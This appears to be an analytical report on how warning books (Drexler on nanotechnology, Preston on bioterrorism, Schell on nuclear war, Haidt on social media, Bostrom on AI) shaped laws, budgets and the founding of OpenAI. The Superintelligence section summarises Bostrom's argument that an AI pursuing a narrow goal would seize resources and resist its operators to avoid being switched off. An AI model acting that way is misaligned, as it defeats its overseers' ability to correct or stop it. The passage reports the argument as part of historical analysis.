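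Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is a good test of this method. In it, Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, introduced general readers to nanotechnology, by which he meant building things molecule by molecule. The book is only partly a warning, since he thought the same technology could cure diseases and end shortages.

### Assemblers and grey goo

In ordinary chemistry, molecules usually drift in a liquid and react when they collide by chance. Drexler proposed an *assembler*, a microscopic machine that would hold a molecule and push it against a chosen spot on a growing structure, so that it bonded only there. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two supporters of the idea, explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the push could supply energy for the reaction. They add that Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything that could exist.

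But an assembler could build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. If their raw materials lasted, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the materials would run out long before then. The danger would come from a machine that could use living things as raw material. Drexler warned that such replicators could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this the "gray goo" problem.

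He did not ask for a ban, because he expected other countries to build assemblers anyway. He wanted democracies to develop them first, keep early replicators in sealed laboratories and prepare defences against hostile ones. He also wanted public forums where opposing experts would argue over technical facts.

### From the book to the budget

The clearest result of Drexler's ideas is the Foresight Institute, which he and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare people for nanotechnology. In 1992 he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing about molecular manufacturing, his later name for building with assemblers (the hearing is listed in the encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler*). Al Gore chaired the subcommittee and became vice-president seven months later, so at least one senior member of the Clinton administration knew of the idea.

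President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and asked Congress for nearly $500 million to fund its first year. In his speech he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who in 1959 had talked about arranging atoms one by one. The possible benefits Clinton named were stronger materials, denser data storage and earlier detection of cancer, none of which requires an assembler.

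The American government would probably have started a programme to fund this research even without Drexler, though he had made the word "nanotechnology" familiar and exciting. Researchers at IBM had invented a microscope that could show single atoms, and in 1989 their colleagues used one to spell the company's name in xenon atoms. The chemist Richard Smalley shared a Nobel prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. By 1997, Western Europe and Japan were each spending about as much on the field as the United States.

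An essay in The New Atlantis (2004) gives Drexler more credit, arguing that politicians who voted for the funding had his molecular factories in mind rather than stain-resistant trousers, which were closer to what the industry was selling. If so, his book helped to raise money for other people's research. This is plausible, but it depends on what legislators were thinking, and stronger materials and a race with Japan would have appealed to them too.

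There is better evidence that Congress took up Drexler's warning. The briefing paper for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2003 cited the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines. In her testimony there, *Molecular Manufacturing*, Peterson told members that near-term products would have modest effects compared with those of the later technology. That December, President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which ordered a study of responsible development covering "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into the environment. That phrase is unusual for a spending law, and whoever wrote it had probably encountered Drexler's idea, directly or through someone else.

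| What Drexler asked for | What the 2003 law provided |
|---|---|
| Develop assemblers before less trustworthy countries do | A single study of "molecular self-assembly" |
| Keep early replicators in sealed laboratories | No such rule, only a study of whether standards were needed |
| Prepare defences against hostile replicators | "Defensive technologies" as a topic in the same study |
| Forums where experts argue over technical facts | Citizens' panels and consensus conferences |

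The first row matters most. Drexler's question in an earlier House version of the bill was whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Congress changed the wording to self-assembly, a different process in which molecules arrange themselves, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. Chemists already knew that self-assembly worked, so the change let Congress avoid Drexler's question.

The same law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, and set none of it aside for building assemblers. Spending since 2001 has reached nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The projects listed in the supplement include anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets, paper water filters containing tiny particles of silver, and nanoparticles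 that carry cancer drugs. Drexler's warning did not bring much money to safety research either. "Responsible development", the category for safety and ethics, accounted for 2.4% of spending in 2024 and about 1% of the $1.45 billion requested for 2026.

### The quarrel with Smalley

Smalley had lobbied for the federal programme and became the best-known critic of assemblers. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he raised two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold the atoms around the site as well as the atom it was adding. Its fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not all fit. They would also bond to the atom they were carrying and be unable to let go.

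Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already do precise chemistry without them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed the rest of the argument. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do the work, and the Foresight Institute quickly publicised this concession. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water could make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that his machines would work without liquid, more like a factory with conveyor belts. Smalley doubted that pushing molecules together would make them react as intended, and accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

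Neither man won the argument. Drexler was right that the fingers were irrelevant, and ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things from instructions. But ribosomes make only chains of amino acids, and he could not point to a working device that built hard materials his way. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the study Congress had ordered, the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be. It recommended paying for experiments that might show this.

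The exchange appeared on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the law and nearly four years after Clinton had announced a programme built around materials, electronics and medicine, so it came too late to explain why the programme left assemblers out. Scientists who depended on public money feared that the idea of grey goo would turn the public against them, and the exchange does show that this was one motive for keeping Drexler at a distance.

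### What happened to the alarm

By then the warning had spread beyond the book. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Drawing partly on Drexler, Joy argued that self-replicating technologies could let a few individuals do damage that had once taken an army. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Congress instead increased the nanotechnology budget. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about swarms of tiny robots that attack people, took the idea to a much larger audience, as the University of Toronto Magazine recounts.

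In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Two months later the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology. The reports probably added to the pressure for a review, but a Canadian campaign group had already called for a moratorium over the safety of nanoparticles. Charles later wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that robots would devour the planet.

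In July 2004, the two academies reported that they had found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about loose nanoparticles, which people might breathe in. They recommended that regulators treat these particles as new substances, even when the same material was already on sale in larger pieces. The alarm about replicators thus helped draw attention to a less dramatic danger that Drexler had not emphasised.

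Drexler had changed his position a month earlier. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that could copy themselves. A factory could contain many small devices that each did one job and depended on the others for parts and power, so none could survive outside. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still described runaway replicators as possible under the laws of physics. Drexler therefore withdrew the claim that the technology would need dangerous machines, but not the claim that someone could build them.

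### Scoring Drexler's warning

The danger gets no score because nobody is known to have built a replicator that could feed on the natural world. Microscopes can move single atoms, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel prize for molecular machines, but none of these devices can copy itself. The harm researchers have found so far comes from simpler products. For example, a team in Edinburgh reported in 2008 that long carbon nanotubes inflamed mouse tissue much as asbestos does.

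The size of the disaster can't be checked against events either, but Drexler's "matter of days" looks too fast. Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators eating the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around twenty months to finish. Faster ones would be easier to detect because they would give off more waste heat. That would leave more time to respond, though the calculation doesn't show that anyone could stop them.

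Drexler's passage on runaway replicators gives no date, but supporters of molecular manufacturing did date its benefits. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular manufacturing would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and to clean up the environment. With three years left in the decade, it has not yet done so.

Drexler's remedy was to develop assemblers under control and prepare defences. No government has tried this, so it gets no score either. None of this is evidence against his warning, but forty years of spending on nanotechnology have not tested it, because so little of the money went to the machines he wrote about.

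### The president and the novel

Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, published in late 1997, is a thriller about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. As fiction, it contains no forecast or proposal for a law. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, reports that Craig Venter, a scientist and entrepreneur who was sequencing human genes, told President Clinton about the book that December. Clinton read it and asked officials what they thought. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, called the plot "theoretically plausible".

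On 10 April 1998 Clinton met seven outside experts at the White House, with several cabinet members listening. He asked whether the fears were realistic, and the experts said yes. The group then proposed spending almost $2 billion on civilian biodefence over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. In June Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million extra and got most of it. The health department's spending on bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in the 1998 fiscal year to $173.1 million in 1999.

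In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), Clinton named *The Cobra Event* and said he had found its sources credible. The next day, in his *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999), he thanked the biologist Joshua Lederberg for assembling the experts, saying that nobody now thought he was "just reading too many novels late at night". He then announced a request for nearly $1.4 billion to protect people from chemical and biological attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dated the start of the administration's fears to the novel's arrival on Clinton's reading list.

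That date is too late. In March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing at least twelve people, and investigators learned that the cult had also tried to make biological weapons. Iraq admitted the same year that it had run a biological weapons programme. In 1996 Congress authorised $42.6 million to prepare for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Ken Alibek, once deputy head of the main Soviet germ-weapons organisation, defected in 1992 and spent years briefing American intelligence officers. He described the Soviet programme on television in February 1998, between Clinton's introduction to the novel and the April meeting. In *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999), Clarke, the White House official who ran the American programme, named Iraq and the Tokyo attack as the events that drew attention to the threat. He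 didn't mention the novel, but an official defending a budget would have had good reason to leave it out.

The novel was not an independent cause, because people in and around Clinton's own government had helped shape its warning. By Wright's account, Richard Danzig, a former Navy official who wanted more biodefence, encouraged Preston and helped him get access to officials. Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the health department, was among those who advised him. Young later moderated the April meeting, according to a photograph caption in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998).

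It probably made him more interested and may have brought the April meeting forward. Lederberg, who had been pressing for civilian biodefence since 1995, had more influence on the size of the request. Young suggested about $100 million a year for the experts' proposal, and Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much.

Some of the money again went to the technology that had caused the alarm. The experts wanted research on engineered germs that nobody was known to have made into weapons, so that the United States could prepare defences. They acknowledged that this research might alarm other countries. Venter urged the government to pay for reading the genes of germs, which was close to his own business. Only one of the seven experts, Barbara Rosenberg, stressed the need for a stronger treaty against biological weapons, and the United States later worked to weaken the inspection plan she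 favoured.

In the January 1999 interview, Clinton said it was "highly likely" that a group would use or threaten to use chemical or biological weapons within a few years. This forecast was almost certain to come true because threats were already common. California had just had more than a dozen anthrax hoaxes. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, who had died before he could be tried. A National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, the deadliest germ attack in American history came from inside the defence programme, though Ivins had worked there since long before Clinton read the novel.

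Nothing like the attack in *The Cobra Event* has happened. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that terrorists since September 2001 have only experimented with crude, low-lethality weapons. The stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics are a poor explanation for this, because they save lives after an attack but do little to stop anyone from attempting one. According to the same article, AI and synthetic biology will probably make such weapons easier to produce.

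## Separating a book's effect from that of public opinion: nuclear weapons and children's social media

Clinton read *The Cobra Event* himself, but a book can also influence a decision-maker by changing voters' opinions. In that case, public opinion should change after the book becomes widely known and before the decision. A book that persuades the decision-maker directly can do so without any change in public opinion.

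Sales figures help separate the two effects because even a bestseller reaches only a small share of the public. The United States had about 170 million adults in 1982. If a book sold a million copies and two people read each one, it would have reached just over 1% of them. An ordinary opinion poll can't detect a change that small, even if the book changed every reader's mind. A book that shifts public opinion must therefore do so mostly by reaching people who never open it, through reviews, television or campaigners. Those campaigners may have been making the same argument before the book came out.

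### The Fate of the Earth and the nuclear freeze

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* appeared as three articles in *The New Yorker* in February 1982 and as a hardback in April. Schell argued that a full-scale nuclear war might kill everyone, and that people had no right to run that risk even if extinction was uncertain. According to Bestseller Archive, the book entered the *New York Times* bestseller list on 9 May, rose to number three and stayed for 18 weeks.

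The book was soon considered influential. In *Freeze*, published that September, deLeon (1982) called it the "normative catalyst" of the antinuclear movement. After Schell died in 2014, the environmental writer Bill McKibben said Schell's essay had played an "outsized role" in catalysing the campaign for a nuclear freeze, as quoted in the Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*.

But the freeze campaign was already two years old. In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed to peace groups that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The groups published the proposal as a manifesto in April 1980. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner's history of the campaign, reports that voters in western Massachusetts approved it that November in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. By March 1982, a month before Schell's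 hardback came out, Time counted freeze resolutions from 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures. Campaigners in California had more than 600,000 signatures for a statewide vote, nearly twice the number they needed. Wittner's history doesn't mention Schell.

Public opinion had also settled before the book came out.

| Date | What pollsters asked about | For | Against |
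|---|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | An agreement to build no more nuclear weapons | 72% | 20% |
| November 1982 | An immediate, verifiable freeze | 71% | 20% |
| 1983, average of five polls | A freeze | 72% | 20% |
| 1984 | An immediate, verifiable freeze | 78% | 18% |

The wording changed after 1981, so the first two rows aren't strictly comparable. But the totals barely changed, which would be unlikely if a book had converted millions of people. A poll showing that most people agree with a bestseller, whether about nuclear weapons or AI, is weak evidence that the book persuaded them.

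Fear of nuclear war did peak in 1982. Powell, who compiled polls from 1980 to 1991 for a University of Chicago thesis, found that in that year's polls an average of about 40% of Americans thought nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The book may have contributed, but so did the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a limited nuclear war. Publishers had noticed the mood too. Time reported that about 40 new books on nuclear issues were due out that year.

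*The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, offers a better test of mass persuasion. As many as 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film's effects. Viewers thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks and became gloomier about surviving one, but the studies repeatedly found no change in their views on arms control. A book with perhaps a fiftieth of that audience probably didn't change people's policy preferences either.

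The best argument for Schell's influence is that his book could have turned readers into activists. Fiske found that antinuclear activists held much the same opinions as other Americans, only somewhat more strongly. The main differences were that activists thought about nuclear war often and in concrete images, and believed they could help prevent it. A vivid book could plausibly make readers think about the subject more. The campaign's national office estimated in March 1982 that it had 20,000 volunteers, so if a million people read Schell and one in a hundred then volunteered, the campaign would have grown by half, but nobody seems to have counted how many did. The book could also have helped fill the rally in New York that June, which drew nearly a million people, but so could the United Nations session on disarmament that was meeting there at the time.

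### What voters and Congress did

In the autumn of 1982, nuclear freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate. They passed in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. In California, where Time had reported early estimates of 65% support, the proposal got about 52%. The lower vote makes it hard to argue that the book's strong sales that summer produced a surge in support, but it doesn't show that the book failed to persuade anyone, because Reagan and his officials had campaigned against the proposal there.

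Congress moved in the opposite direction. In August 1982, while the book was still selling well, the House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149. The Democrats had gained 26 seats in between, which explains much of the change, and legislators had also seen the referendum results. Campaigners had also targeted individual congressmen. One commercial, transcribed in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, urged voters in Peoria, Illinois, to reject their congressman because he had voted against the freeze. Stations in six of the target areas, however, had not agreed to sell time for such advertisements.

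Voter pressure may not have been the only reason for the change. The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* (1983) found that prominent people in government, business, universities and the press were closer to the public than to the administration on arms control. Some legislators may simply have agreed with their constituents. The resolution was not binding, and the Republican Senate rejected its own version.

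Evidence that the book reached politicians directly is thin. Senator Alan Cranston of California said he accepted Schell's thesis that all-out war could end the human race, while calling it "unprovable", according to the Global Governance Forum's *Jonathan Schell*. This shows that Cranston cited the book's argument, and probably that the book reached him. But he needed little persuading. He had led a campaign for world government more than thirty years earlier, and Schell also thought that nations would eventually have to give up their sovereignty to be safe. The freeze's supporters in Congress did not adopt that remedy, since the freeze would have left both superpowers with every weapon they had.

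The White House was reacting to the campaign. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled that many there saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, told Wittner that he had led an interdepartmental group to oppose it. In April 1982, a month after senators announced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner credits the movement with this change and with much of the disarmament that followed, though Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 probably mattered more to the later treaties.

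*The Fate of the Earth* therefore helped set the agenda and may have recruited activists, but the referendums and the House resolution would probably have happened without it.

### Whether nuclear war could end humanity

Schell's forecast gets no score because it was conditional on a full-scale nuclear war, which hasn't happened. He also claimed only that extinction was possible, so even a war that left survivors could not disprove his claim. Later research can still show whether he had good reason to worry.

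He relied heavily on a 1975 study by the National Academy of Sciences, which found that nuclear explosions could destroy much of the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Soon after the book came out, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to a different danger, smoke from burning cities and forests. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from a large war could block most sunlight and cool inland areas to between −15 and −25°C, an effect they called nuclear winter. In a companion paper in *Science*, Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues concluded that they could not rule out human extinction.

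That calculation left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included more of both, found much milder cooling, and judged the chance of a global apocalypse vanishingly small. The danger looked worse again in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it high into the atmosphere, where it could stay for years. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

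These estimates depend on how much cities would burn and how high the soot would rise. Researchers at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if five billion people died, as estimated, more than a billion would survive. Schell was right that the indirect effects of a war could kill far more people than the bombs, but he missed what now looks like the main mechanism. The research doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it hasn't ruled it out.

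### The Anxious Generation and the Australian law

The American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation* on 26 March 2024. He argued that smartphones replaced play in childhood between 2010 and 2015, and that this caused a surge in adolescent anxiety and depression. He recommended no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play.

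On 28 November 2024, Australia's federal parliament passed the first national law barring under-16s from holding social media accounts. The next day Peter Malinauskas, premier of South Australia, told reporters that his wife had read Haidt's book and told him to read it and "do something about it", according to The Star's *Australian social media ban started with call to act by politician's wife* (2024). After the law took effect, he said that she had finished the book one night and told him, "You better do something about this!", according to CBS News' *Australia's new social media ban for kids started with a mom saying*.

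Malinauskas gave both accounts after the law had passed, when he had good reason to make its origin an appealing story, but the dates are consistent with what he said. On 14 May 2024, seven weeks after the book was published, his government argued for a ban in the state parliament (Parliament of South Australia, 2024). It then asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia's highest court, to work out how a ban could operate. French delivered a 276-page report in early September, and Malinauskas briefed the prime minister and the other state leaders on it, according to the Premier of South Australia's *Premier welcomes national support for social media ban for children*. On 10 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a national law that French's work would inform. The federal bill, like French's model, required companies to take reasonable steps to keep children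 off their platforms and put a regulator in charge of checking that they did.

French had proposed a ban for under-14s, with parental consent at 14 and 15. The federal age limit of 16 matches Haidt's recommendation, but News Corp's newspapers and a campaign led by a radio presenter also took up the demand for 16 in May 2024, and the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised in June to introduce it if elected. These other demands weaken the match as evidence that the government adopted Haidt's recommendation, though he may have influenced the people making them.

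Pressure for such laws also predated the book. The US surgeon general had warned about social media and adolescent mental health in 2023. Florida's governor signed a social media ban for under-14s the day before *The Anxious Generation* came out, although a legal challenge delayed the ban. South Australia had already banned phones in schools, so Malinauskas's government did not need Haidt to convince it that phones could harm children.

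A YouGov poll in August 2024 found that 61% of Australians supported banning under-16s from social media, so the ban had majority support before the government promised it. By November support had reached 77%. Politicians and newspapers probably caused most of that increase, since by then both main parties had endorsed the ban and the book had been out for eight months.

This is unusually good evidence that a book directly influenced a politician. *The Anxious Generation* probably caused South Australia to act when it did. Its effect on the national law is less certain. Both main parties were committed to an age limit and an election was due by May 2025, so Australia would probably have passed a similar law within a few years. French's report made it easier to pass one in 2024. Britain, France, Spain and others have since moved towards similar laws, but their moves aren't evidence of what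 Australia would have done without the book, because those countries were watching Australia.

### Whether social media caused the distress

Adolescents in several countries report more distress than they used to. In a national survey by the US government, the proportion of girls aged 12 to 17 who had major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase social media caused.

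In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Haidt and his colleagues replied that this average mixed boys with girls and television with social media. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, objected that correlations can't show which came first, because unhappy teenagers may turn to social media.

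Experiments can deal with that objection. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about the same size, too small to distinguish from zero.

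By a rough calculation, the effect in the experiments is far too small to explain the whole rise. If symptoms follow a bell curve and the whole curve moved, an increase from 12% to 29% requires a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly seven times that effect. Some of the rise may also reflect greater willingness to report symptoms.

Haidt replies that these experiments test the wrong thing. Many last only days, so they may measure withdrawal, and they mostly study adults. More importantly, they remove one person from social media while everyone else stays. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends, but a class that quits together might start meeting in person. The objection is reasonable, but experiments on individuals can't test it, so evidence for the larger, group-wide effect is still missing. Social media probably does some harm, perhaps more to girls who use it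 heavily, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the rise.

### First results from schools and from Australia

School phone bans remove phones from whole groups, so they come closer to the test Haidt wants, though only during school hours. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English schools in 2025 and found no difference in pupils' mental well-being between schools that restricted phones and schools that allowed them. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones less during the school day, but not significantly less overall. The effects on learning look better. David Figlio and Umut Özek found in 2025 that a ban in Florida raised test scores slightly in its second year, after an initial rise in suspensions. In a randomised trial with about 17,000 Indian college students, collecting phones before class raised grades by about 0.09 standard deviations. South Australia's government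 told parliament that its school ban had cut violence by 29%, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

The national ban took effect in December 2025 and covers ten platforms, as Humayun reported for CNN. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months after the ban began, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents said they used fake accounts. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, did not change among younger children and rose among those over 16. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have risen too, the law reduced it by somewhat more than the small fall recorded.

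The online safety regulator's data show a clearer effect on accounts. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The regulator blamed weak age checks and is investigating five platforms. The government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and has compared the ban to drinking-age laws, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Children don't seem to have turned to AI chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their chatbot use.

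None of these figures measures anxiety or depression. Four in five Australian under-16s were still on social media in March, so Australia had not yet tried what Haidt recommended, and this report does not score his remedy.

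## AI risk books and the people who founded and funded laboratories

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a good test of a book's influence on founders and donors, because Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended it before co-founding OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT.

Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used "superintelligence" to mean an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. He argued that such a system could be deadly without hating anyone. A system whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would have reason to seize resources, because more computers would help, and to resist its operators, because being switched off would stop it. The first superintelligence might also improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how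 to control such systems before anyone built one, and he wanted any project that succeeded to serve all of humanity, but he did not tell his readers to start a laboratory.

### From the recommendation to OpenAI

On 3 August 2014, a month after the book came out in Britain, Musk tweeted that it was "worth reading" and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The tweets show that Musk cited the book and was probably exposed to its arguments.

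In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, for research on keeping AI beneficial. There is better evidence that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced this gift than that it influenced any other decision described here. Musk made the gift five months after recommending the book, and the money paid for roughly what Bostrom had asked for. A joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom received about $1.5 million of the first grants. But Musk announced the gift within days of a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where he met researchers who wanted the same thing, and those conversations may have influenced him as much as the book did.

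Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic" and said superhuman machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. His reasoning closely followed Bostrom's. He expected a machine to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, and he thought survival would be a useful subgoal for many machines. However, other writers had published both points years before the book.

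Altman's first response was to seek regulation, and in March 2015 he and Musk began drafting an open letter to the American government. On 25 May he emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he sent Musk a plan for a laboratory and suggested holding back the letter until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces these messages, which came out through litigation and OpenAI's own publications. The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015.

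OpenAI's founders adopted one part of Bostrom's remedy and changed another. Their announcement promised AI that would "benefit humanity as a whole", which resembles Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve everyone. However, they planned to keep AI safe by spreading it widely, so that no single company or person controlled it. Bostrom had warned that competition between projects could lead developers to neglect safety, and that a world with many superintelligent machines could still go badly for people.

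In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted raised a similar objection with Musk and linked to a blog post arguing that open AI was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company would become less open as it got closer to building AI. He called the danger a "hard takeoff", a phrase from older online debates, whereas Bostrom's term was "fast takeoff". The difference is slight evidence that the founders were also getting these ideas from sources other than Bostrom.

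### What came before the book

Several of the events that people cite to explain OpenAI happened before anyone could have bought a copy of *Superintelligence*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2012 | Hassabis warns Musk about AI |
| 2013 | Musk quarrels with Larry Page of Google, by Musk's account |
| January 2014 | Google agrees to buy DeepMind |
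| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends it |
| February 2015 | Altman recommends it |
| May 2015 | Altman proposes a laboratory to Musk |
| December 2015 | OpenAI opens |

Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, in a California state court, recounts the early history. Musk met Hassabis in 2012, and the two talked at SpaceX's factory about the greatest threats to society. Hassabis stressed the dangers of AI, and Musk grew more worried. When Musk learned in late 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy it first. He told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. After the sale, he began hosting dinners about how to counter Google and make AI safe.

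A lawsuit is a self-interested account, but Musk also told CNBC in June 2014, before the book came out, that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology that could turn out to be dangerous. The book therefore can't have started his concern. Pasick notes that Musk also endorsed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), which makes much the same argument about machines that seek resources and protect themselves.

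*Superintelligence* may have influenced Altman more than Musk, although accounts of its influence usually focus on Musk. In 2014 Altman wrote that general-purpose AI would be the biggest development ever in technology, a claim about its importance rather than its danger. A year later he called it a threat to everyone alive and recommended Bostrom's book. Three months after that, he proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI.

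Altman could also have learned the argument in conversation with people who read drafts of his posts. He thanked several of them, including Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time ran a research institute devoted to the dangers of superintelligence.

Altman also needed a reason to act in 2015, and Google's lead in AI gave him one. His proposal was about who would build AI first, and he would have had the same worry about Google if he had learned of the danger from Barrat or Amodei. The book probably made OpenAI's founding more likely, perhaps by ten or fifteen percentage points, but that is a guess.

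### What the 2026 trial showed

Later in 2024 Musk filed a second lawsuit, in federal court, accusing Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the charity he had helped to found. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. He said Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reported his conclusion as "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'."

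Musk's lawyers put the quarrel in 2013, which would make it an earlier cause than the book. But *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Page used the word at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If so, the insult can't explain Musk's decision, because he had already agreed to Altman's plan for the laboratory on 24 June. The two men may have had the argument more than once. Musk's lawyers may also have emphasized the quarrel because it makes a better courtroom story than two years of growing worry about Google.

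Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This fits the emails, in which he and Altman mention DeepMind constantly. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won.

Musk and Altman both had reason to slant their accounts of Musk's motives. Musk told the jury that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, but then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

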